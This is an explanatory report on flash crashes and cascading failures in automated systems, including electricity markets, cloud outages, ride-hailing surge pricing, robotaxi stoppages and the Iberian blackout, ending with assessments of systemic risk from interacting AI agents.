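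Batteries can also leave a market abruptly with plenty of charge left. On 20 April 2026, Queensland needed local reserves that could lower the grid's frequency within one second. At 5:30 p.m., one battery was supplying 255.57 MW of energy, just over the 255 MW maximum at which it could also provide this reserve. Another was supplying 205.22 MW, just over its maximum of 205 MW. Together they could no longer provide 234 MW of cheap reserves, more than the 180 MW the state needed. The price was $15,800 per MW for five minutes, and no more than $1.84 in the rest of that half-hour. The event was about as brief as a flash crash, but it occurred because two batteries happened to slightly exceed their technical limits at the same time.

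### What batteries did to Australian prices overall

Extreme days are a poor guide to the overall effect of batteries. Heynes reports that the regulator's annual review found lower wholesale prices in 2025 than in 2024 at all times of day. The review attributed part of the fall in evening prices to new batteries, which offered power at moderate prices. Very high prices also became less frequent. Evening prices were still well above their pre-2022 levels.

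The improvement continued in the quarter that included the South Australian spikes. Across the whole market, half-hour prices exceeded $3,000 per MWh six times in April to June 2026, down from 83 times in the same months of 2025. Five of the six were in South Australia, but the state's average price still fell from $166 to $95. Very high prices contributed $13 of the $95, compared with $46 of the $166 a year earlier.

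Batteries don't fully explain why extreme prices became less common in Australia, because the winter was mild and new wind and solar farms had also opened. But if large numbers of batteries regularly made prices less stable, extreme prices should have become more common as the fleet grew. South Australia's experience suggests a narrower risk, which is that a region used to relying on batteries every evening can lose most of them at once after a long spell without wind.

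## Failures in data markets and transport

All the failures in the electricity markets showed up in prices. Many data and transport systems have no price that changes quickly enough to reflect a sudden shortage, so a queue forms instead. These cases are still relevant because a flash crash can be a fall in available supply as well as a move in price. Software also responds to a long wait much as it does to a high price, by repeating the request, trying elsewhere or holding on to what it has.

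Prices moved in Amazon's early market for spare computers, in the MakerDAO auctions of March 2020 and in ride-hailing at airports. The Amazon outage of October 2025 and the stoppage of San Francisco's robotaxis two months later involved queues but no price movements. A simulation of driverless cars that avoid parking fees falls in between, because the fee stays fixed but the cars cause a traffic jam by avoiding it.

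### Spare computers by auction

Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), began auctioning its spare computing capacity in 2009. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances* explains the original rules. Customers named the most they would pay per hour for a machine. AWS compared the bids in each region, calculated a "spot price" for each type of machine, and shut down any machine whose customer had bid below that price.

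Customers paid the spot price rather than their own bid, so a very high bid seemed to protect them from a shutdown at no extra cost. *Reliable Provisioning of Spot Instances for Compute-intensive Applications* (2011) points out that spot prices should still have had a ceiling, because AWS rented identical machines at a fixed "on-demand" price with no risk of being outbid. Yet between 5 July and 15 October 2011, spot prices rose above the on-demand price on several occasions for most machine types and in most data centres.

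A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the on-demand price is 10 cents an hour and 100 customers each want one machine. Sixty bid $1, expecting never to pay it, which makes sense as long as few others do the same. The other 40 bid 4 cents. With 80 spare machines, the price is 4 cents. If full-price customers then take 30 of them, only 50 are left for the 60 high bidders, and the price jumps to $1.

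The evidence that such bidding caused the real spikes is thin. AWS did not publish its formula, so outsiders had to infer it. The spikes may have come partly from changes in how many machines AWS offered.

AWS ended the bidding in 2017. A customer now asks for a machine and gets one if there is capacity, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Update*. AWS sets the prices with an algorithm it doesn't disclose. Chelupati and Pary write in *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model* that these prices "adjust slowly over days and weeks". Many types of machine, though not all, became more expensive after the switch.

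Slower price changes removed the price spikes but not the shortages behind them. When prices take days to rise, customers have no price incentive to give up machines during a sudden shortage, so AWS has to refuse some requests or take machines back. Slow price changes can also encourage hoarding, as they did among supermarket shoppers, because keeping an idle machine costs no more during a shortage than before it.

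Most of the industry has no fast spot price that could crash. According to Rackspace's *History of Spot Instances*, Google and Microsoft never auctioned their spare machines. Rackspace brought the auction back in 2024, so it has an interest in presenting auctions favourably.

None of this shows that customers have hoarded computing capacity, since a firm that reserves processors a year early may need them. Showing hoarding would require records of rented machines that sat idle during a shortage and evidence of why customers kept them.

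### Ether for nothing

MakerDAO is a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain. In March 2020, users could lock up ether, Ethereum's currency, in a "Vault" and borrow DAI, a coin meant to be worth a dollar. If the ether lost too much value, the system auctioned it to bidders called Keepers, who paid in DAI and typically used bots.

On 12 March, as the coronavirus pandemic shook markets, ether fell to about $88, less than half its earlier value. Holders rushed to sell or move their coins, and every transaction needed room in one of Ethereum's blocks. Ethereum did not yet have its automatically adjusting base fee, so users chose how much to offer. Average fees rose to 78 gwei (billionths of an ether) on 12 March and 85 on 13 March, compared with about 12 in the days that followed, according to Consensys' *How the Ethereum Blockchain Network Performed During the Global Market Shocks*.

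The Keepers' bids needed space in the same blocks. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* says the congestion delayed many transactions and caused others to fail. Some auctions therefore ended with winning bids at or just above zero. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* estimates that bidders who paid high network fees obtained over $8 million worth of ether in this way.

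Suppose an owner had locked up ether worth $6,000 and borrowed 4,000 DAI. In a working auction, the winning bid would cover the debt and the owner would get some of the ether back. If the winning bid were zero, the bidder would pay only the network fee and take all the ether, and the owner would get nothing. The 4,000 DAI would stay in circulation with no collateral behind them.

Glassnode puts this unbacked DAI at over $4.5 million, while The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) puts the bad debt at around $4 million. The price data that triggered the auctions also arrived late, so vaults that should have gone to auction when ether was at about $100 did so only after it had fallen further.

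The price crashed only inside the auctions, and anyone could still sell ether for roughly $100 elsewhere. The auctions failed for lack of bidders. Panic in the wider market affected them because both used the same crowded network.

Consensys concluded that Ethereum's fees had worked as intended, because the network kept running and fees soon fell. That is compatible with what happened at MakerDAO, because the fees gave scarce block space to whoever paid most, and a bidder who expected to get $6,000 of ether for nothing could afford a high fee.

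### How repeated requests keep a service down

A computer service can stay down long after engineers have repaired the fault that brought it down. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the name "metastable failure" for this. The most common cause is that programs resend requests that get no answer, as computers did on the Berkeley link in 1986.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can answer 35 requests per time step. Clients normally send 30 new requests per step, and any client still waiting repeats its request every four steps. Each repeat uses as much of the server's capacity as a new request, even if the server has already answered the original.

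Suppose new requests jump to 70 per step, so the queue grows by 35 per step. If the surge lasts two steps, 70 requests are waiting when it ends. A new request then waits two steps, nobody sends a repeat, and the server's spare capacity of five requests per step clears the queue in 14 steps.

If the surge lasts six steps, the queue reaches 210 requests and the wait is six steps. Clients now send every request at least twice before they get an answer. New requests are back to 30 per step, but with the duplicates about 60 soon arrive, and the queue grows by about 25 per step. Once the wait passes eight steps, clients start sending third copies. The server is fully busy, but much of its work is answering requests it has already answered. The threshold in this example is a queue of about 140 requests, or four steps of work.

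Limiting the number of repeats doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests per second and normally receives five. Its clients wait five seconds for an answer and repeat a request up to five times. In the simulation, the load rises to 15 requests per second for ten minutes and then returns to five. The server did not recover in the remaining half-hour when its queue had room for 150 requests, but it did when the queue had room for only 35.

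The likely reason is that a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times as long as clients will wait, so the server works on requests that they have already given up on or repeated. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds. The shorter queue turns away more requests during the surge, but clients get timely answers to the ones it accepts.

These failures partly resemble a flash crash, in that available supply collapses suddenly and participants' reactions to one another cause most of the damage. Unlike a flash crash, the collapse doesn't reverse by itself, because repeated requests keep the queue long enough to produce more of them. Brooker (2021) quotes Bronson and colleagues' view that this loop is the root cause, rather than the event that triggers it, since many different events can start it.

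Another case that Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe, from a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, looks more like the oscillating batteries. A program there kept a set number of servers active. When some crashed, the others became overloaded and failed to report in time, so the program put them to sleep and woke idle ones instead. Waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, which left even fewer servers to share the load, and the number of active servers kept oscillating. The program removed supply when supply was scarcest, as the relays on small generators do when the grid's frequency drops.

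*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identifies 21 likely metastable failures from hundreds of public incident reports and adds one from inside Twitter. It attributes at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to such failures. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the public cases, and the outages commonly lasted four to ten hours. Because companies mostly publish reports on serious incidents, the sample can't show how often services get through a surge without trouble.

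### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, AWS's data centres in northern Virginia had an outage that lasted more than 14 hours, although the original fault lasted less than three. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the outage in detail.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Two copies of the program that updates its internet address were running at the same time. One fell behind and replaced a new address list with an old one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the address blank, so other programs could no longer find the database.

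One of those programs manages the physical computers that AWS rents out. It holds a "lease" on each one, which it has to renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. During the fault, leases gradually expired, so AWS couldn't start customers' new machines on the affected computers.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The address goes blank and leases begin to expire |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the address, and the program starts to renew the leases |
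| 4:14 a.m. | With renewals still failing, engineers limit new work and restart some of the program's servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | All leases are back, but a backlog of network settings has built up |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings are up to date again |
| 2:20 p.m. | Most services are back to normal, but some data-warehouse customers wait until 4:05 the next morning |

Between 2:25 and 4:14, the program tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts expired before it could finish them. It put each failed attempt back in the queue, which kept the queue too long for the next attempts to succeed. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely matches a metastable failure. The engineers had no established procedure for the collapse, and the program recovered only after they cleared its queues.

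Another feedback loop began later that morning. Some new machines went into service before receiving their network settings, so their automatic health checks alternately failed and passed. Each change removed or restored capacity and added to the checking system's load. As that system slowed, other safety software took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off part of this automation, which returned the healthy capacity to service.

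The outage is weaker evidence about markets with many independent bidders, because the repeated attempts came from AWS's own software and AWS doesn't blame customers' retries. Still, AWS's programs reacted to one another in a way that checking any one of them alone would probably not have revealed.

Customers' programs could also mistake the failure for a shortage. They received "insufficient capacity" errors although the physical computers were there and machines that were already running stayed healthy. Such an error doesn't show whether computers have run out or the system that assigns them has failed. If programs respond by requesting machines elsewhere, or by keeping idle ones next time, they can cause a real shortage. The post-mortem doesn't report that this happened.

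There was no price to rise or fall during the outage. Most data from devices has no price either, and the automated market for it is still too small to provide a useful test.

### Drivers who switch off their apps

Ride-hailing fares rise when drivers are scarce, so drivers have a reason to create a shortage. Reporters found that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps together in the evening. Once the fare had risen, they switched them back on and took riders.

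Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, explain the incentive with two drivers who compete for an average of $D$ riders, where $D$ is between 1 and 2. If $S$ drivers are online and $S$ is less than $D$, the fare is

$$p = p_{\text{base}} + p_{\text{max}}\,\frac{D-S}{D},$$

where $p_{\text{max}}$ is the largest possible surcharge. If there are enough drivers, riders pay only the base fare.

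For example, suppose the base fare and the largest surcharge are both $20 and there are 1.5 riders on average. The fare is $20 with both drivers online, about $26.67 with one and $40 with none. If only one driver goes offline, the other is sure of a ride, and the offline driver gets one only half the time. If both stay online or both go offline, each gets a ride three-quarters of the time. The table shows their average earnings.

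| | Driver B stays online | Driver B goes offline |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A stays online** | A: $15, B: $15 | A: $26.67, B: $13.33 |
| **Driver A goes offline** | A: $13.33, B: $26.67 | A: $30, B: $30 |

Each driver does best by copying the other, so there are two stable outcomes, as in a bank run. Either both drivers stay online or both go offline. But if the average number of riders is 1.8, going offline pays better whatever the other driver does. If the average is 1.5 and the maximum surcharge is $10, staying online pays better, again whatever the other driver does.

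Schröder and colleagues recorded about 28 million Uber fare estimates on 137 routes in 59 urban areas between 31 May and 25 June 2019. At Reagan National Airport, Uber's surcharge jumped repeatedly in the evenings, although the expected trip length was steady. Between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., the surcharge showed no clear relation to the number of seats on arriving planes, which the researchers used to estimate demand.

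Researchers found similar spikes at six other places in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai. The spikes don't prove that drivers were withholding rides there, because the researchers could see fares but not how many drivers were online. A simulation with 160 drivers also produced repeated evening spikes, but its drivers followed a strategy designed to maximise their joint income. It therefore shows what cooperation would look like but doesn't explain how strangers in a car park manage to cooperate.

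The Reagan National case closely resembles a flash crash in both price and supply. Many participants withdrew at the same moment, the fare jumped without any obvious change in demand, and supply and fares soon returned to normal. Unlike the battery overshoot, it involved deliberate cooperation between people.

Uber had already limited the surcharge in response to the reports, but the spikes still occurred, and those recorded all reached the same height. Schröder and colleagues warn that a limit can even backfire if riders are very sensitive to price. A very high fare drives such riders away, which makes it risky for drivers to go offline, whereas a limited surcharge may keep enough riders willing to pay to make going offline worthwhile.

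A company that runs a fleet of driverless taxis can set its own fares, so it doesn't need this trick. Privately owned driverless cars that work for a platform could use it, especially if they all run the same earnings software. Schröder and colleagues expect similar incentives wherever an algorithm sets prices from current supply and demand, and mention proposed pricing schemes for power grids. The trick works only if sellers can come back before the price drops. In a day-ahead electricity auction, an owner who withholds an offer can't return and sell at the auction price.

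### Driverless cars that avoid parking

Driverless cars could also jam a city without any price changing. *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) considers cars that drop off their owners in downtown San Francisco and then wait for them. A car can pay to park, look for free parking further away, go home or drive around. Driving around costs less per hour when traffic is slower, so cars that wait this way benefit from congestion.

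In the simulation, each waiting car turned onto the slowest street at every junction, unless that street was close to gridlock. The cars didn't communicate, but even a few hundred of them ended up on the same streets and slowed one another down. With 4,000 cars, less than 15% of peak parking demand, their speed fell below 2 kilometres per hour. Cars that turned at random moved about 5 kilometres per hour faster.

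At 2 kilometres per hour, an electric car costs $0.48 an hour to run, while drivers who paid for parking downtown paid an average of $2.94. At that running cost, circling was the cheapest choice for 40% of the 86,453 daily trips in the data. Millard-Ball estimates that car travel to, from and within downtown would more than double, mostly because people would make more trips by car if waiting cost less.

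Most road users help to clear a jam by avoiding it, but these cars head for jams, so a jam attracts more of them. This feedback loop is probably too slow to cause a flash crash, and it may not start on its own. At the ordinary afternoon speed of 14 kilometres per hour, circling costs $1.98 an hour and is the cheapest choice for only 6% of trips, so most owners would have a reason to let their cars circle only if many others already did.

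Once the jam formed, it could sustain itself. In the study, the trips on which cars circle add up to about 46,000 hours of waiting a day. Spread over 12 hours, that is about 3,800 cars at a time, close to the number at which the simulated traffic slowed to 2 kilometres per hour.

The simulated streets contained only waiting cars, with no buses, pedestrians or ordinary traffic, and parking prices didn't fall as customers left. Millard-Ball presents the results as an illustration, not a forecast. Fleets might also behave differently from private owners, because a company with many cars on the same streets loses money when they slow one another down. Fakhrmoosavi (2023) cites a simulation of San Francisco in which making conventional ride-hailing cars park raised revenue by 22%.

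Millard-Ball proposes charging for time spent on the road. If parking costs $4 an hour and circling costs $0.48, a charge of $3.52 an hour makes circling cost as much as parking. A charge per kilometre would work badly by itself, because it would give waiting cars another reason to drive slowly.

### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

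Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

Waymo doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, but a made-up example shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose its staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number received to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes.

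Requesting confirmation was a sensible precaution for a single car, but it failed because the power cut gave hundreds of cars the same reason to do so at once. This is herding, as when chargers respond to the same tariff, except that the cars were competing for people's attention instead of electricity. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, also saw no sign of a software failure in the cars themselves and called the incident an "operational management failure", according to Fortune (2025).

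Axios reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which could have added to the delays by stopping cars from contacting the staff at all, but Waymo doesn't mention this in its account. The dark traffic lights had also caused gridlock among human drivers, so the robotaxis caused only part of the congestion.

The stoppage could have become a metastable failure if stuck cars had caused further requests for help. Waymo doesn't report such a loop, but the conditions for one existed. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

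Waymo ended the stoppage by having its cars pull over and then return to their depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about power cuts, so that cars could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should go further and require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake, when stopped cars could block ambulances and fire engines.

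## Could a local crash spread?

The San Francisco power cut stranded Waymo's cars, but the cars did not make the power cut worse. A crash can spread much further if each system it reaches disturbs the next one. Crashes can also happen in many places at once because the systems there share a fault. Cutting links between systems stops a crash from spreading, but it doesn't remove a shared fault.

Disturbances can spread along power lines, through linked electricity prices and unpaid bills, and between the grid and the data centres it supplies. Shared software and AI models can also make distant places fail at the same time. The evidence is strongest for the physical channels.

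### Data centres that leave the grid together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic switches tried three times from each end to reconnect the line, so the voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25% and 40% of normal. No dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, reports in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres.

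The data centres disconnected themselves rather than being cut off by the utility. A data centre switches to batteries when the voltage dips, and many return to the grid within moments. But some were set to count dips and, typically after three within a minute, stay on backup power until somebody reconnected them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours.

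With less demand, the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and the voltage climbed to 7% above normal. Operators brought the voltage down, and NERC found no threat to the grid. This was herding, because many sites followed similar rules in response to the same voltage dips, but they were reacting to a broken line, not to one another.

In July 2026, data centres also reacted to one another. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports that another line failed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the voltage on the grid. The high voltage then caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. Total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, slightly less than the two losses combined. PJM reduced generation and was back within its balancing limits in nine minutes.

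Each megawatt lost in the first wave was followed by a loss of about 0.37 MW in the second, so the feedback was too weak to keep growing. That ratio would change with the amount of nearby demand and the voltage at which each site disconnects. Although prices played no part in the feedback and the grid lost demand rather than supply, the event is the clearest record of one group of automated customers setting off another.

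Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies caused the problem by copying the same designs from site to site. No individual setting was wrong, but nobody had coordinated the settings with one another or with the utility's switches. NERC counted two drops in demand above 1,000 MW in 2025, according to Savalia, and has also reviewed similar drops at crypto mines (NERC, 2026). A week before the 2026 event, the US energy regulator ordered NERC to write binding standards for such customers. PJM expects the rules on staying connected through a disturbance to follow in 2027.

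Grids also depend on data centres, because trading programs and charger controls run in them. A grid disturbance could knock out that software, and the devices it controls could then make the disturbance worse. This longer loop is less likely because the backup power that surprised the grid operators is meant to keep the computers running. Neither Virginia review reports such a loop.

### The Iberian blackout

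On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity within about 90 seconds. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) reports that the blackout affected 55 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. In *28 April 2025 Blackout* (ENTSO-E, 2026), the panel attributes the collapse to many interacting factors. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the final report's conclusion that the key factor was ineffective voltage control in Spain.

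Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between parts of the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while lightly loaded power lines produce it and raise the voltage. Because reactive power is hard to send over long distances, each area has to control its own voltage.

Power flows on the grid twice began to oscillate in the half-hour before the blackout. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, calmed the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, among other measures. These measures left many lines lightly loaded, so voltages rose, though they were still within limits. The table is based on the panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and Bialek's account.

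| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants in Spain reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
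| 12:33:21 | Protection devices open the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Spain's renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the 500 MW reduction removed about 100 megavars of absorption (the megavar is the unit of reactive power). The plants near Granada had been absorbing another 165 megavars when they disconnected. Each loss raised the voltage further, which made more plants disconnect. When the frequency then fell, an automatic defence cut off customers to save the grid. This raised the voltage even more because those customers had also been absorbing reactive power, although Bialek reports that the collapse would have happened anyway.

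Several safeguards failed to stop the rise in voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than 75% of the reactive power Red Eléctrica had asked for. Staff had to switch on other absorbing equipment by hand, and about 42% of its capacity was still off at 12:32. Many plants had protection settings that didn't match the requirements, and some disconnected at voltages they should have withstood.

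A simultaneous reaction to prices may have helped start the Iberian blackout. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the panel gives a rapid cut in solar output after negative prices as an example of a change that strains the grid. The panel's briefing also lists fast changes in plants' output settings among the causes. But the solar example is a general warning, and neither account links the 500 MW reduction on 28 April to prices. Bialek writes that the exact reasons for some of the early events are unknown. Missing data is part of the difficulty, and pv magazine reports that several plant owners told the panel they had no fault records.

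Even if prices caused the whole 500 MW reduction, they would explain only about 100 megavars of lost absorption, less than was lost in the Granada disconnection alone, and the plants that disconnected afterwards were responding to voltage. The market also had a slower influence, through scheduling rather than a sudden common reaction. Red Eléctrica had requested ten thermal plants for voltage control, but market results had left them out of the day's expected generation, according to Argus Media's *TSO error, generation loss led to blackout* (2025).

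The blackout fits the definition of a flash crash in supply if automatic protection devices count as participants. Supply collapsed in seconds, mainly because plants reacted to the effects of other plants disconnecting, but full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The blackout isn't evidence that bidders can cause one, and nobody has shown that hoarding was involved.

Defection is harder to rule out, because power stations that supplied too little voltage control faced no financial penalty. That doesn't prove any of them chose to fall short. The panel did not assign legal responsibility, and Red Eléctrica denies that it failed. Spain's regulator opened investigations into the grid operator and the large power companies in April 2026.

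The blackout is evidence both that a local failure can spread and that it can be contained. Portugal lost all its power because its grid was so closely tied to Spain's, even though its renewable plants helped to control voltage and none of its generators had disconnected before 12:33:18. France lost supply only briefly, in a small area near the border, because the lines connecting it to Spain disconnected. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) explains that voltage problems stayed largely within Iberia, while frequency disturbances reached the whole continental grid but did no significant harm there.

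### Prices, debts and shared suppliers

European electricity prices can fall together because the auctions send power from cheap areas to expensive ones until the prices are equal or the cables are full. Once a cable is full, a further price fall on one side no longer affects the other.

DNV's *Power Markets Weekly* reports a day-ahead price of −€478.80 per MWh in France on one Sunday in 2026, and even lower prices in some other countries. The lowest price in the Iberian market that day was only −€5.25. Low demand and strong sunshine caused the fall, so it wasn't a flash crash. The limit that kept most of the fall out of Iberia would also restrict the spread of a flash crash, but it can make the local price move more extreme, as South Australia's import limits did in June 2026.

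Debts have no such physical limit. Suppose a trader sells 1,000 MWh it doesn't have and then owes €5,000 for each one. If it can pay only €1 million of the €5 million, another firm has to bear the other €4 million and may then be unable to pay its own bills. The company behind the mistaken Finnish offer came close to the trader's position.

Debts from a brief crash can harm firms that took no part in it, but usually too slowly to spread the crash itself. In February 2021, a severe freeze in Texas kept power prices near their cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour for days. The freeze was a real reason for prices to rise, but the case shows how slowly the debts are settled. Brazos Electric, a large cooperative, filed for bankruptcy after the grid operator billed it about $2 billion, and the dispute over who should pay continued long after power was restored.

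A failure at a shared supplier can spread much faster. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate. Amazon's outage in October 2025 affected many services that relied on its data centres in one region. These events show that companies with no direct dealings can fail together, although neither was a market crash.

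Britain's government can designate such suppliers as critical, which brings them under closer supervision by financial regulators. Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained in April 2026 that the government had still not used these powers, according to Insurance Journal (2026). A Treasury minister expected the first decisions that year.

AI models may be another shared supplier. Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, separate a failure that passes between agents from a fault in the model they share. If each failing agent makes an average of 0.8 others fail, one initial failure leads to about five in total, because

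$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.8} = 5.$$

If each failure causes more than one other on average, failures can keep spreading until they run out of agents to reach. Dividing the agents into separate groups lowers that average. But neither this grouping nor adding more agents built on the same model helps when a fault in that model is triggered everywhere at once, as with the shared trading errors described earlier.

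Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove this risk, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance. The conclusion rests partly on the assumption that nobody can intercept an irreversible action once an agent has decided on it. This is reasonable for a battery that responds in under a second, but less so for a program that submits offers an hour before delivery. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers and describe fitting the theory to real markets as the main open problem.

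### What the assessments of AI agents rest on

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), by researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes how AI agents could cause a crash in a future power grid. In its scenario, trading programs process a favourable forecast for renewable energy and buy electricity contracts. Other programs detect the rising price and also buy. Trade news reports the increase, which attracts more buyers, until a power-station failure or profit-taking makes the price collapse.

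Each step is plausible, and Darius and colleagues cite studies of herding in energy markets during past crises. But they argue for the chain as a whole without having observed or simulated it. In their scenario, good news about supply makes the programs buy, which is odd because abundant renewable power should lower electricity prices. Electricity contracts also expire at delivery, so a bubble has little time to grow. The researchers acknowledge that mature trading programs might not follow a trend blindly. They present the scenario as a way to identify risks, and they don't estimate how likely a crash is or how far it would spread.

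In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ask how separate markets of AI agents should be from the human economy. They call the degree of connection "permeability" and expect a large, highly permeable agent economy to emerge by default. A special currency for agents, with controls on converting it into ordinary money, could keep some losses inside the agent economy. But a completely sealed market would be useless, because its agents could not buy or do anything of value outside it.

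Their evidence for contagion is an analogy with the crash of May 2010, which spread from futures to shares within minutes. This supports the claim that linked markets can fall together. It is weaker support for the claim that a flash crash would do widespread harm to the real economy, because most prices recovered the same afternoon. A separate currency would offer little protection in electricity markets, because 600 MW of batteries responding to a price in agent tokens would still deliver 600 MW to the grid.

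*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, sorts agents by who can govern them. One organisation may control all of them, as with a company's fleet of batteries. Several organisations may follow common rules, as on a power exchange. Or the agents may meet on the open internet, which has no central authority and where failures can affect whole populations of agents. Any one company can do less to stop a failure the further the system is from having a single owner.

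This paper is a useful account of who could act, but it doesn't measure how often failures spread. The researchers, from Gradient Institute, chose which risks to cover and point out gaps in the evidence. They also limit their analysis to agents based on large language models. That excludes chargers that follow a fixed rule, such as starting at midnight, although a million of them could affect a grid more than a few hundred of these agents.

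The Bank of England can ask financial firms what AI they use. Its Financial Policy Committee found in spring 2026 that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that threatened the financial system. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) warns that the risks will probably increase, potentially rapidly, and asks for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

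The Bank of England has begun using scenarios and simulations to test for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). By July, the Bank was also warning that AI had significantly increased the risks from cyberattacks and operational failures, as AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* reports. The Bank based its finding about current use on its supervision of real firms, but its warning about future herding is a forecast. Neither covers battery owners or charger manufacturers, whom the Bank doesn't supervise.

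None of the four assessments documents AI agents spreading a crash from one market to another. The recorded cases of physical spread, in Virginia and Iberia, involved protection equipment following fixed settings.

### What a global crash would take

A global electricity crash would have to begin on several grids at almost the same time, because it could hardly spread from one to another. Continental Europe, Britain, Australia and the eastern United States have separate grids. Direct-current cables connect some neighbouring grids, but they don't automatically pass on a change in frequency. If a cable carrying 1,000 MW fails, the receiving grid directly loses no more than 1,000 MW.

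The most plausible common cause is therefore a fault in software or an AI model that controls devices on several continents. It would have to affect enough devices on each grid for their combined change in power to exceed the local reserves. Continental Europe's fastest reserve is 3,000 MW, which about 430,000 chargers would match if they all switched together at 7 kW each. A manufacturer with a million chargers there could have far fewer plugged in and ready to charge at any one moment. Even a 3,000 MW change would not necessarily cause a blackout. The eastern US grid coped with a loss of about 3,800 MW of demand in July 2026.

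The devices would also have to keep making the problem worse after the initial shock. Otherwise, reserves and control-room staff could restore the balance, as they did in Virginia. The danger is greatest on a grid that is already short of reserves or voltage control, but several grids would seldom be in that condition at the same time.

Time zones help keep a local crash from spreading. In winter, when cheap charging starts at midnight in London, it is 7 p.m. in New York and 9 a.m. in Tokyo. Markets also differ in how often prices change and whether the grid operator publishes a live price that batteries can follow, so a trading strategy that causes overshoot in the Netherlands may not do so in Japan.

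These differences protect well against a shared reaction to prices but poorly against a faulty update, which could switch devices off whatever the local time or price. A company can reduce that danger by updating its devices in stages. A worldwide financial shock could also bypass the barriers between markets by forcing energy traders on every continent to find collateral at once. That crisis would last days or weeks, and most power stations could keep running while their owners looked for money.

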